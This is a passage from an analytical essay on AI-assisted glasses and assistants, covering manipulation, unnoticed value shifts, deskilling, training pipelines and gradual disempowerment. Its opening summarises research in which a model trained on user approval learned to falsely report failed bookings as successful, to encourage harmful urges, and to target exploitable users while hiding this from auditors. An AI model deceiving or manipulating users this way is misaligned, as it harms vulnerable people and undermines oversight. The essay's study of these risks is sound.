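Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this effect in simulation. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on the approval of simulated users. In one setting, a ticket-booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. In another, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as a temptation to use drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing with them, so the model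 learned to encourage the urges.

The model learned to give manipulative answers even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded them. The background notes for these users hinted that they were gullible or over-dependent on the therapist. The model learned to pick them out and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. An auditor who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with these users. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed little change. Williams and colleagues also used another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data, but this sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

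The users were language models designed to be exploitable, and Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic. The experiment therefore cannot show how often this happens to real people, but it does show that a developer who optimizes only for user satisfaction can end up with a system that targets the most vulnerable users.

Competition for an audience can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social-media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Harmful content, such as misrepresentation or disinformation, became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Many of the increases were small in absolute terms. For example, one model's misleading sales pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. Human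 judges preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 cases. The two exceptions were falls in disinformation in one model's social-media posts, from 7.78 to as low as 5.53 per cent. The other model's rate nearly tripled, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta also used a loop of this kind, with millions of real people, to improve the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team released a model, collected conversations, trained the next version on what annotators and users seemed to like, and tested it against the old one for a week. One signal was whether the user replied within ten minutes. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement. The largest increases were 8.8 per cent in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4 per cent in how much they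 used them when they did.

The remaining version shows how such a loop can fail. It scored 70.7 per cent for predicted appeal, compared with 50 to 65 for successful versions, but people who used it engaged 2.9 per cent less. It had learned to score well on the model that predicted users' reactions, and it overused emojis. That model, the equivalent of the thermometer in Rosenberg's analogy, was wrong. The team noticed the problem and corrected it.

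Nie and colleagues did not measure manipulation, and people may have chatted more because the characters had become more enjoyable to talk to. The models also became better at following instructions, and the company screened them for safety. But the engagement figures would also have risen if some users had grown unhealthily attached. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, make this point about robots that adapt to their users. They write that if a company measures success by engagement or acceptance, "the metrics may constitute the risk". For example, a rehabilitation robot might score well by avoiding the hard exercises its patient needs.

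Whether this counts as manipulation is disputed. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), possible definitions depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, each of which is hard to establish in a machine. Wang (2026), in *Dual manipulation of individuals by non-invasive intelligent technologies and its risk governance*, distinguishes three approaches. One looks for malicious intent behind the algorithm, another treats manipulation as an exercise of structural power, and a third finds it wherever designers are indifferent to users' rational autonomy. A booking assistant that lies to avoid a bad rating would count as manipulative under the third approach but not the first. An influence can bypass a person's judgment without anyone intending it, and the traveller still has no ticket even if the developer meant no harm.

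### Values that shift unnoticed

In the cases so far, the wearer knows what she wants, and the assistant gets her to do something else. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, worry that an assistant could also change what she wants. They divide autonomy into competence, the ability to make good decisions in some field, and authenticity, which requires that a person's values be her own. Either can fail in one part of a person's life while the rest stays intact.

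Values change all the time, and philosophers disagree about what makes a change authentic. Buijsman and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, the person must be able to become aware of the change. Otherwise she cannot judge whether the new value fits who she is. Suppose the sales representative's glasses draft her letters and rank her clients, and always put quick sales ahead of long-standing relationships. After two years, she has come to see her slower clients as a nuisance. No single letter deceived her, and she would sincerely say that she endorses her priorities.

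Most accounts of manipulation focus on a particular act that somebody induced, so they may miss a change in a person's values. Buijsman and colleagues consider such a change worse than ordinary manipulation because it is harder to repair. A person who has lost some competence can sometimes regain it by putting the system away. But if her values have changed, she may not notice, and she will use her new values to judge any attempt to restore the old ones.

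One difficulty with this condition is that people also pick up values from parents, colleagues and newspapers without noticing. If all such values are inauthentic, few people have authentic ones. Buijsman and colleagues require only that awareness be possible in principle, which many ordinary influences allow. A woman can ask herself, for example, whether she has begun to talk like her boss. An assistant that adapts to her privately is harder to check because nobody else sees the same suggestions. The evidence Buijsman and colleagues give for unnoticed shifts is still limited. It includes an experiment in which most people missed the slant of a biased writing assistant, but whether such shifts add up over years is still a hypothesis.

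Commercial pressure could steer the drift. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for assistants that learn each user's preferences, but concedes that they might gradually shift those preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions, which it calls "preference laundering". A user could then be fully satisfied with an assistant that had changed her preferences to favor what its sponsors sell.

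### Small effects and stubborn people

Advertisers have tracked people across the internet for two decades, and most people still ignore most advertisements. This is evidence against the premise that a loop can steer its target effectively. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) shares many of Rosenberg's worries but accepts that targeted advertising usually has little effect on any individual, citing its very low click-through rates. It predicts that AI agents will be more effective because an agent would know its user like a close friend, but people often don't follow a close friend's advice either.

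People also resist attempts to manipulate them. According to the psychological theory of reactance, which Wang discusses, people who feel that something threatens their freedom are motivated to restore it, sometimes by doing the opposite of what they are being pushed to do. Users can also train the algorithm. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user who commits to a pattern of behaviour, such as ignoring tempting but worthless videos, so that an algorithm optimised for engagement has to offer better content.

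Both kinds of resistance have limits. Reactance requires a person to notice the pressure, so a hidden influence may never provoke it. In the model, the user knows what she values and her preferences stay fixed, which Buijsman and colleagues doubt. The reply still seriously weakens the picture of a person as a thermostat-controlled house, but it does much less to answer the worry that slight pushes in one direction add up across a population.

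### Choosing another assistant

A wearer who dislikes her assistant can buy a different one, so companies that want to keep her have a reason not to manipulate her. This reply challenges the premise that a sponsor's objective can keep influencing the assistant without driving wearers away. It works well for crude manipulation. If the glasses recommend three bad restaurants in a row, she will stop listening, and a rival can advertise that it takes no money from restaurants.

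It works less well for influence that she does not notice, or notices and likes. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an assistant learns about its user over years, so if she leaves, the new one will serve her less well at first, however honest it is. Price may matter as well. In *Do We Need Responsible XR?*, a position paper on extended reality (virtual and augmented reality), McGill, O'Hagan and colleagues (2025) cite a projected cost of $10,000 for Meta's Orion glasses. They fear that people who cannot afford such devices will accept subsidised ones, and that whoever pays the subsidy will want data and control in return. These people would then have to choose between sponsored glasses and none, while their colleagues and competitors all have a pair.

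McGill and colleagues also describe an experimental system by Kasahara and colleagues that combines a brain scanner with an image generator and adjusts the pictures to bring about a chosen mental state. McGill and colleagues warn that the same method, built into everyday glasses as an imperceptible filter, could become a "perfect" manipulation machine. This is a distant prospect because the system depends on functional MRI, which glasses do not have. But if such a filter were built, wearers could hardly avoid it by choosing a different product, since they could not perceive it.

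Wang would not count a system as manipulative if its workings are transparent, users can leave easily and completely, and they can ignore its suggestions without getting worse service. These conditions are a useful test of how much the freedom to switch is worth. Glasses that stop giving directions when the wearer turns off personalised offers would fail this test.

Warning users is another way to give them a real choice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) studies an interface that exposes an AI agent's manipulative tactics during a conversation. The paper cautions that a user may recognise manipulation and still follow the advice. A warning system could also become a "protective honeypot" that makes people feel safe enough to keep talking to the agent when the safest course would be to switch to another one or stop.

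### An assistant on the wearer's side

Rosenberg assumes that somebody other than the wearer sets the target. Kapoor and colleagues propose to change that with "agent advocates", assistants that users control and that act only in their interests. Even when its user is tired, such an assistant could show her the products on a shopping site without the advertisements, block attempts to track her, and make it easier for her to move between services.

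Human agents, such as brokers, already owe the people they represent a legal duty of loyalty, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers how that duty applies to AI. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopping assistant that a platform has secretly told to favour certain sellers. The user gets an item that meets her requirements and doesn't notice that she has overpaid. Agency law treats this loss as a harm. A duty of loyalty would therefore cover the paid restaurant suggestion without anyone having to prove that the dinner was bad.

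Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI agent is loyal. They also note that a company could start with loyal assistants and later change its mind, and that earlier attempts to reduce the power of digital platforms have often failed. They therefore call for capable models that platforms do not own, affordable computing power, open technical standards and rules that stop platforms from blocking independent agents.

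Being loyal to users' interests is also different from pleasing them. The model in Williams and colleagues' study had no sponsor, and it went wrong because it was trained to win its users' approval. A loyal assistant would have to tell users things that earn it bad ratings, and its maker would have to keep offering it despite those ratings. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that loyalty would not prevent common-mode failures either. An attacker who corrupted a popular assistant of this kind would reach all its users through the source they trusted most.

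Even so, this reply would weaken Rosenberg's conclusion the most. If it is right, sensing, memory and adaptation are not threats in themselves, because a device can use all three to help its wearer.

### What a ban on influence loops would forbid

Rosenberg wants to ban control loops, but his wording varies. In VentureBeat, he writes that conversational agents should not form control loops around users at all. In the paper, he would ban real-time feedback loops in which agents optimise their persuasive impact. He is more careful in the essay, where he would forbid loops that aim to talk users into anything they did not explicitly ask for help with. He would allow requested loops only for medical, health and educational purposes, case by case and with the user's consent.

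These differences affect adaptive tutors. A tutor that explains fractions, sees from a pupil's answer that she is lost, tries a diagram and checks again has gone through all four steps, so the broadest wording would forbid this. The wording in the paper might allow the diagram but not the encouragement that gets a discouraged pupil to try one more exercise. The essay would permit both if she opted in. It would also let a smoker ask for help with quitting, but apparently would not let anyone ask for persistent help with saving money, finishing a novel or leaving in time for the train. It is hard to see why a competent adult should not have such help.

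A ban would also miss some worrying manipulation. Every conversation involves detecting a reaction and adjusting to it, so a regulator would have to single out loops by their goal, and a company that trains for satisfaction can truthfully say that persuasion is not its goal. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring an AI system's intention from its designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects. Using foreseeable effects would cover more of these cases. But a ban on real-time loops would not have applied to Meta's process, which adjusted its characters between versions, over weeks or months.

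Rosenberg's other proposals each remove one part of the loop, and most are easier to check:

| Proposed rule | What it takes from the loop | What wearers might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Outlaw conversational advertising | The sponsor's objective | Cheaper, subsidised devices |
| Limit the use of emotional data | Reactions that wearers give off without choosing to | A tutor that notices confusion |
| Forbid storing behavioural data | Learning from one day to the next | Reminders of past meetings |
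| Announce sponsored speech and mark virtual products visibly | Concealment | Very little |

Rosenberg says that platforms do not need to keep behavioural data to provide augmented reality. This is true of drawing a virtual book on a desk, but the sales representative bought her glasses partly to remind her of what a client told her in March. A rule that let her keep such records under her control, and barred the company from using them to persuade her, would preserve more of what she wants.

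Outlawing paid objectives in conversation looks like the best of these rules. It targets the conflict of interest without restricting tutors, and it would cover trivial purchases as well as ruinous ones, whereas the EU's ban on manipulative AI has a threshold of significant harm. Its main drawback is that some people would pay more for their glasses. It would not address manipulation that arises from training for approval. For that, Andriella and colleagues suggest a different test, in which evaluators compare an assistant's influence with the user's own goals rather than just detecting influence or counting satisfied customers. Given the experiment by Williams and colleagues, evaluators would also have to look separately at the users who are easiest to exploit, because an average over all users can hide them.

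## The argument that augmentation makes people and institutions dependent

An assistant that acted only in its wearer's interests, as Kapoor and colleagues propose, would take no money from restaurants and would not exploit her tiredness, but after five years she might still be unable to do her job without it. The argument about dependence therefore does not assume a sponsor or a harmful objective. It consists of three claims: people lose a skill when they delegate the work that exercises it; institutions stop training new experts because machines do the work that beginners used to learn on; and competition keeps people and institutions from opting out, even if they see the danger. Different writers defend different claims, and a reader can accept one and reject the next.

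### How delegation erodes a skill

Suppose the sales representative's glasses draft some of her letters and she writes the rest. Let s be her skill at writing letters, from 0 (none) to 1 (as good as she could ever be), and let a be the share of letters she delegates. Each month, her skill changes by

0.2(1 − a)(1 − s) − 0.1·a·s

The first term is learning, which is larger when she writes more of the letters herself and shrinks as she approaches her best. The second term is forgetting, which grows with the share she delegates and with the skill she still has. The rates of 0.2 and 0.1 are invented for illustration.

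Her skill settles at s = (1 − a)/(1 − a/2), where learning and forgetting balance. If she delegates half her letters, that is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. If she delegates nine tenths, it is 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. The decline is slow enough to miss, since if she starts at 1 and delegates nine tenths, her skill is still 0.91 after one month and 0.59 after six.

Now suppose that the glasses write letters of quality 0.9 on the same scale. Once her skill has settled, her results look like this:

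| Share delegated | Her own skill | Average quality with the glasses | Quality during an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Nine tenths | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| All | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

On an ordinary day, her letters are better if she delegates nine tenths of them than if she delegates half. Her employer would notice the difference in skill only during an outage. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) presents a simulation based on the same idea, that the effects of delegation can stay hidden while tasks are familiar and appear when conditions change.

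She can also get stuck relying on the glasses. At a skill of 0.67, every letter she writes herself is worse than one from the glasses, so this month she does better by delegating more. Writing all her own letters for six months would make her better than the glasses again, but the letters would be worse at first.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, analyse a model of this kind in which people delegate more whenever the AI's results beat their own. If the share they delegate is fixed, skill settles at a single level, as in the illustration. If the share adapts, there are two stable outcomes, one with full skill and no delegation and the other with full delegation and no skill. Which one a person reaches depends on where she starts. Beginners are more at risk because even modest delegation can lead them to the low-skill outcome, and a better AI widens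 the range of starting points that end there. The danger in this model comes from letting short-run results determine how much people practise. Huang and Vishnoi present the model as qualitative and did not calibrate it to real learners.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) adds the assumption that learning requires some existing skill, which makes recovery much harder. With a learning rate of 0.2, a person whose skill has fallen to 0.01 would regain about 0.2 in her first month of full practice in the illustration above, but only 0.004 under the paper's equation. In the paper's simulations, human ability collapses abruptly once AI reaches about 85 per cent of expert level. This threshold is lower for AI that covers a wider range of tasks, and calculators do not cross it.

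The threshold comes from the simulations, and the evidence for it is weak. Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate in each of four fields to match a single observed decline, which many other models could also match. A larger test tracks school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, but much else changed in schools over the two decades it covers. By their measure, GPT-4 passed the threshold in March 2023, so the collapse should already be under way.

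The general claim that unused skills fade is much better supported than any of these numbers. Experiments such as *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) have measured losses directly. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that surveys linking heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking do not prove the claim, since weaker thinkers may use AI more.

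### Earlier tools and the extended mind

Losing a skill or becoming dependent is not necessarily bad. The neuroscientist Vincent Clark (2014), in *The ethical, moral, and pragmatic rationale for brain augmentation*, counts housing, clothing and agriculture as augmentations and points out that most people would soon die if they lost them all. Few people would give up farming for that reason, so critics of dependence on AI need to explain why it is worse.

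People can fall back on many separate sources of food. Millions of farmers grow many different crops, so a bad harvest in one region rarely starves the others, whereas a single AI model could fail for everyone at once. Clark also considers the worry that growing dependence on technology could lead to humanity's demise. He replies that nobody can predict this, and that technologies for improving thought have brought great benefits so far. Most of those benefits come from tools such as writing and mathematics, which no supplier can switch off.

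A more philosophical defence denies that the person has lost anything. It draws on the extended-mind thesis, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. *Doom Researching* (2026) summarises the thesis as holding that a notebook, map or calculator can count as part of a person's cognitive system if it is reliably available, consistently used and well integrated with their thinking. On this view, a sales representative who can find her way only with her glasses can still navigate, and part of that ability is now in the glasses. Testing her without them would be as odd as testing a short-sighted driver without spectacles.

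Whether AI assistants qualify is less clear. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the classical conditions require a person to automatically endorse what the tool provides, as she does when she reads an address in her own notebook. An AI assistant composes something new, so she has to decide each time how far to trust it. The paper proposes a separate category, "adaptive extension", for tools that need calibrated trust. *Doom Researching* describes later work in which Andy Clark calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits that help people choose which thinking to hand over.

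Even if the glasses count as part of the sales representative's mind, the problem of dependence remains. An outage would resemble a sudden brain injury, and a company could alter part of her mind overnight with a software update. The extended-mind thesis is a good reason not to conclude that people have lost an ability whenever they fail without their device. It also gives her a stronger claim to secure access to the glasses and to control over changes to them.

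### Narrow skills and broad ones

Relying on a tool can be well worth some loss of skill, as it is with calculators. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that researchers overlook deskilling as an AI risk, accepts that calculators do little or no harm to adults who already know arithmetic. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain that losing some speed at mental arithmetic is acceptable because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is self-contained, and mistakes usually have minor consequences.

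Ibrahim and colleagues call this narrow deskilling and argue that language models risk broad deskilling, which would affect connected abilities such as critical reasoning, writing, judgment and the handling of emotions. They give two reasons to worry about it more. First, language models are not yet reliably correct across all these areas, so people who lose the abilities cannot safely rely on the tool instead. Second, people use these abilities to evaluate everything else, including the tool. Someone who has forgotten long division can still see that a £4,000 restaurant bill for two must be wrong, but might pay it if they have also lost the habit of questioning figures.

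*Position* (2026), a paper on AI as part of the self, makes a similar distinction between earlier tools and generative AI. Earlier tools often led people to reorganise and specialise their mental work without any general decline, whereas generative AI also explains, weighs evidence and recommends. The paper attributes deskilling more to "unstructured delegation" than to AI, and suggests requiring assistants to justify their answers, signal uncertainty and use varied sources.

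The argument about broad deskilling is incomplete, because abilities can be connected without all declining together. A sales representative who stops writing letters still negotiates, plans her week and argues with her brother. For her judgment to decline broadly, she would have to delegate many kinds of thinking at once, or the loss of one skill would have to weaken the others. A general assistant makes such wide delegation quite likely, because the same glasses can help with letters, plans and the argument with her brother. It is less certain that losing one skill would weaken the others. Research on older tools cannot settle the matter. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that early findings on generative AI disagree with the record of previous technologies, and that results from static tools may not carry over.

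### Why augmentation does not stay separate from automation

A person can choose to keep practicing a skill, but an institution also has to replace experts who retire. According to popular business books, managers can avoid deskilling and job losses by augmenting employees instead of automating their work. Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, reviewed three such books and concluded that managers cannot separate augmentation from automation, a problem they call the automation–augmentation paradox.

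Augmentation can lead to automation because experts who work closely with a machine help turn their judgment into a model that it can apply without them. At JPMorgan Chase, experienced human-resources managers spent a year working with an AI system to identify what predicted a job candidate's performance. The bank then automated the assessment. At the fragrance company Symrise, an AI system searched a database of 1.7 million fragrances for links between ingredients and types of customer. Master perfumers spent two years confirming, rejecting and refining these links, and the system could then generate ideas for new fragrances by itself.

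Automation then created new work for people to do with the machine. Symrise's perfumers now enter each customer's wishes into the system, choose among the formulas it proposes, and use it to adjust the doses, sometimes over hundreds of rounds. A change in circumstances can also bring people back into an automated task. For example, if bankers start to need data-science skills, the records of past employees no longer help much in judging new candidates, and managers have to rework the hiring criteria.

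Favouring either automation or augmentation feeds a harmful cycle. When a company automates to cut costs, its competitors have to follow. The company's experts leave or get out of practice, until it no longer has the skills to change its own processes. A company that insists on augmentation spends heavily on projects in which people and machines learn from each other. Many of these projects fail, and managers who need to justify the expense may spend even more.

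Only the automation cycle leads directly to dependence, but the paradox undermines the assurance that people are safe as long as they stay involved. Symrise's perfumers stayed involved for two years and supplied the knowledge used to automate part of their work. They still had plenty to do, because choosing a fragrance requires a human sense of smell. It is less clear how the next generation of perfumers will learn to choose well if they never have to create formulas.

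Raisch and Krakowski propose combining the two approaches through "selective deskilling", in which people hand over the tasks machines do better and develop the skills at which people outperform machines. Their example is the Swiss bank UBS, whose investment bankers used to spend 45 minutes on each client request to transfer funds. The bank automated this task, and the bankers used the time to develop trading strategies with another AI tool. This is the same trade people made with calculators, applied to a whole workplace, and it depends on people having more skilled work to move up to. Raisch and Krakowski were confident they would, partly because each machine could do only the task it had learned. General-purpose language models don't have that limit, so the cycle may now end in automation more often than they expected.

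Huseynova, in *Addressing Deskilling as a Result of Human-AI Augmentation in the Workplace*, interviewed eight people, among them an AI strategist at a Canadian bank, a workforce consultant and several AI researchers. Most welcomed the loss of manual and data-entry skills if it freed people for better work, but several saw augmentation as a first step towards replacing people. The strategist said the bank did not aim to lay anyone off and would let weaker performers leave through normal turnover. Huseynova adds that a company might then find its output unchanged and never refill the posts. The consultant thought better tools would deskill people more, because someone with a good summary no longer has to read the document. Huseynova did not interview workers about their own loss of skills, so these are the views of observers.

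People who keep working alongside the machine may also find the work harder. *Humans and Technology* (Murray, Rhymer and Sirmon, 2021) introduced the term "conjoined agency" for arrangements in which people and technology jointly shape an organisation's routines. *Competing with smart machines* (Fisher and Fleming, 2025) describes the harmful side of such arrangements in a study of British passenger-train drivers and their managers. Drivers needed exhausting levels of stamina to work with semi-automated trains. Managers also warned them that driverless trains were imminent, so drivers tried, and often failed, to perform like robots, which Fisher and Fleming call "human robotic mimesis". The study documents strain but does not show that drivers lost skills. Still, a railway that relies on drivers to take over when the automation fails needs alert drivers and recruits who believe the job is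 worth learning.

### Who trains the next experts

Beginners in many professions learn by doing easy work. A junior lawyer reviews simple contracts and a junior programmer writes routine code, while a senior colleague corrects the mistakes. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes this as the way complex professions reproduce themselves, and warns of a "generational thinning of expertise" if AI takes over this work.

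A sensible firm might stop training juniors once an AI tool can do their routine work. Suppose, using invented figures, that employing and teaching a junior for eight years costs £600,000, and that she does £400,000 worth of routine work in that time. Once trained, she will be worth £1 million more than her pay to whichever firm employs her, but there is an even chance that she will leave for a competitor. The firm expects to gain £500,000 for a net cost of £200,000, so it trains her. If an AI tool can do the routine work for almost nothing, training her costs the full £600,000 and the firm expects to lose £100,000, although the industry as a whole would still gain £400,000.

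*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) makes the general argument that, because contracts between juniors and employers are incomplete, a technology that makes senior workers more productive can reduce the future supply of the expertise it complements. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) adds that the work left for juniors is the hardest in the firm. Firms used to get cheap labour in return for training juniors, but now they have to accept visibly worse results for a while if juniors are to learn on this work unaided.

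Some employers already reason this way. In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), an interview study of software engineering, a senior engineer whose company had let many juniors go asked, "What can a junior engineer do better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription?" But a large company in the same study assigned juniors work according to formal training programmes, regardless of the effect on immediate productivity. The decline is therefore not automatic, at least where a company can wait for the benefits of training.

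The damage takes years to appear. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) notes that a junior developer whose learning suffers in 2025 would not be expected to do senior design work until 2030 to 2035. A hypothetical firm has 100 experts, five of whom retire each year, and takes eight years to train a new one. If it stops recruiting today, it will still have 100 experts in eight years, because the juniors already in training will replace those who retire. After ten years it will have 90. If it notices the problem then and resumes recruiting, the number will still fall to 50, because ten years' worth of recruits are missing.

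An institution does not need to preserve every skill. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that gunpowder put archers out of work and the printing press did the same to scribes. Armies do not train archers as a backup for guns. The important exceptions are skills people need to supervise the machine or replace it in an emergency. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of a future in which people can delegate a task but cannot accurately judge the outcome.

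Institutions could also train people differently. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests giving juniors tasks slightly beyond their current ability, with AI help that the system withdraws as they improve. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) sketches a career ladder for call centres in which juniors practise by correcting AI output, then move on to evaluating quality, designing AI conversations and supervising operations. It is uncertain whether people can learn to judge a difficult call without handling many ordinary ones. The paper also leaves open whether firms will pay for such ladders. In the invented example, a junior's supervision of AI would have to be worth at least £100,000 over eight years for her employer to break even on training her, which does not seem unrealistic.

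### Competition and gradual disempowerment

A prudent firm could keep training juniors at a loss, but its competitors would avoid that cost and could hire away its experts. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to the economy, culture and the state together. It argues that humanity could permanently lose influence over these systems through incremental improvements in AI, without any AI suddenly seizing power.

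So far, people and institutions have depended on each other. Employers need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them reasons to treat people well. If AI does more of the work, the economy and the state will need people less, though people will still depend on them. In gradual disempowerment, dependence therefore becomes one-sided, unlike that between Licklider's fig tree and its insect, which could not do without each other.

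Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures that make it hard to refuse AI. A company or country that keeps people in roles that AI can perform more cheaply falls behind competitors that replace them. People also act on what they expect AI to do. A student who thinks that AI will soon overtake radiologists may decide against ten years of training, and a hospital may stop funding radiology posts. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". It can make human skill decline before AI is good enough to replace it, so even a mistaken forecast could create dependence.

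Network effects make it harder to leave. If clients' assistants arrange meetings directly with the sales representative's assistant, she loses access to those clients when she gives up her assistant. Attempts to protect people in one part of society can also move the problem to another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend more on a state that needed them less.

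Vincent Clark accepts that a useful augmentation can put pressure on everybody to adopt it, but he compares this to literacy. People who cannot read are at a serious disadvantage today, yet no one would deny literacy to everyone else for their sake. Clark thinks the same would hold for an equally beneficial form of brain augmentation. This is a good reply to the view that pressure to adopt a technology is enough to condemn it. But literacy is a skill that people themselves possess, and it helped to spread political power. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about pressure that favours systems that do not need the people who adopt them.

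The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, people hardly protest, organise or change their minds, although societies have often fought over new technologies. Jedlička expects movements and counter-movements, countries that take different paths, and perhaps major conflict before AI reaches the abilities people fear. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

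This objection greatly weakens the prediction of a smooth and irreversible decline. It is weaker evidence that any one person or firm can opt out, because the resistance Jedlička has in mind is mostly collective. Collective action is also the obvious remedy for the training problem. If every firm in the industry had to pay into a fund that gave employers £150,000 for each junior they trained, training would become profitable again, and the industry would keep its experts. The difficulty is that firms would have to agree to this while they still had all the experts they needed.

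### How far greater reliability would help

Ibrahim and colleagues' first reason for fearing broad deskilling was that language models still make too many mistakes. This reason weakens as the models improve. Suppose the glasses make 50 serious errors in 1,000 letters and a skilled sales representative catches 80 per cent of them, so ten get through. If she loses so much skill that she catches only 10 per cent, 45 get through with the same glasses. But if new glasses make only five errors in 1,000 letters, at most five get through, even if she catches none. If she still catches 10 per cent, the glasses can make about 11 errors before more than ten get through, so in this example they have to become about four and a half times as reliable to make up for her lost skill.

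That improvement is achievable for many tasks, although users need to see it in their own work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* warns that benchmark scores overstate how reliable AI is in actual use. The remaining errors may also be the hardest to detect.

Reliability is a weaker answer to the second reason, that people need judgment to evaluate everything else. A sales representative with an excellent assistant may rarely need her own judgment on questions of fact, but she still has to decide what she wants from her career and whether the assistant serves her interests. An assistant that makes no factual errors can still steer her towards a sponsor, and its accuracy might make her less likely to check for this.

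Better reliability can also make the remaining failures worse. In the letters illustration, suppose the service is down one day in 100 and the sales representative delegates half her work. An outage lowers the quality of her letters by about 0.12, from 0.78 to 0.67. If the service improves to one outage in 1,000 days and she responds by delegating everything, each outage lowers the quality by 0.90. Her average loss from outages is slightly smaller, but a single outage is almost eight times as bad, and it may affect all her colleagues at once. Regular unaided practice would reduce the damage. In Park and colleagues' simulations, occasional AI failures helped preserve human ability, which suggests that institutions should schedule days without the system. Requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks unaided also helped, though at the illustration's rates it would keep the sales representative's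 skill at only 0.33.

More reliable AI adds to the risk of gradual disempowerment. Earlier tools took over particular tasks and left others for people to do, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become able to do those too. Employers need people who can check AI's work if it makes mistakes, but not if it is always right. Giving up each skill might then be as reasonable as giving up mental arithmetic was, and people could still end up with little that employers or governments need from them.

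## Laboratory studies of devices that act on the body and the senses

The argument for gradual disempowerment is about whole economies, and nobody can rerun an economy to test it. Experiments with devices that move people's muscles or change what they see and feel address a smaller part of the argument. Most of these experiments study one wearer at a time, but they can show how it feels to share control with a machine and which designs make people feel they have lost control.

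### A glove that closes the hand

Liu and colleagues built the Flytrap Hand, a glove that uses electrical muscle stimulation to make the wearer's hand grab objects. When a distance sensor detects something 4 to 8 centimetres away, electrodes pass a current through muscles in the hand, and the thumb and first two fingers close. In a pilot with four people, gripping took an average of 140 milliseconds with the glove and 180 without it.

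The researchers call such a device a "superpower" because it extends an ability beyond its natural limits. The superpower is "unfortunate" if it also causes discomfort or makes the wearer's body less predictable or harder to control. They deliberately made the Flytrap Hand unfortunate. The hand closes automatically, and it opens in one of two ways, depending on the mode. In one mode, electrodes on the forearm force it open at a random moment. In the other, it opens when the wearer lifts the little finger.

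Twelve people did the same tasks in both modes and with the stimulation off. The first task was to move eight objects, including a pen, a boxing glove and a tissue box, as quickly as possible between a table and the floor three metres away. In the second, they watched a series of letters and clicked whenever one matched the letter two places earlier, while picking up and putting down a coffee cup when they heard a signal.

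| Average result | No stimulation | Random release | Little-finger release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to move the objects | 53.3 s | 72.1 s | 72.3 s |
| Objects placed correctly | 98.4% | 95.8% | 96.9% |
| Cup movements missed or forgotten | 21.5% | 13.2% | 18.8% |
| Accuracy on the letters | 48.8% | 46.8% | 37.4% |
| Sense of agency (13 to 91) | 77.0 | 43.5 | 51.5 |

The glove made people more than two seconds slower at moving each object, although the pilot suggests that it saved them 0.04 seconds per grip. In interviews, they said that the glove sometimes grabbed too early, and that they had to pick up things they had dropped or wait for the hand to open. Six of the twelve nevertheless believed that it had improved their reaction time. It may have done so, even though they took longer to move the objects.

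People made significantly fewer mistakes with the coffee cup when the glove used random release than when it gave no stimulation. Neither mode significantly changed their accuracy on the letters. Random release left people feeling least in control but produced the fewest mistakes with the cup, so a manufacturer that measured only those mistakes would choose it.

Sense of agency fell sharply in both modes. The questionnaire combines a positive score for feeling in control with a negative score for feeling helpless. The paper lists a negative score of 16.42 for random release, the same as for no stimulation. The random release score must be a misprint, because the paper's other figures imply about 33.6.

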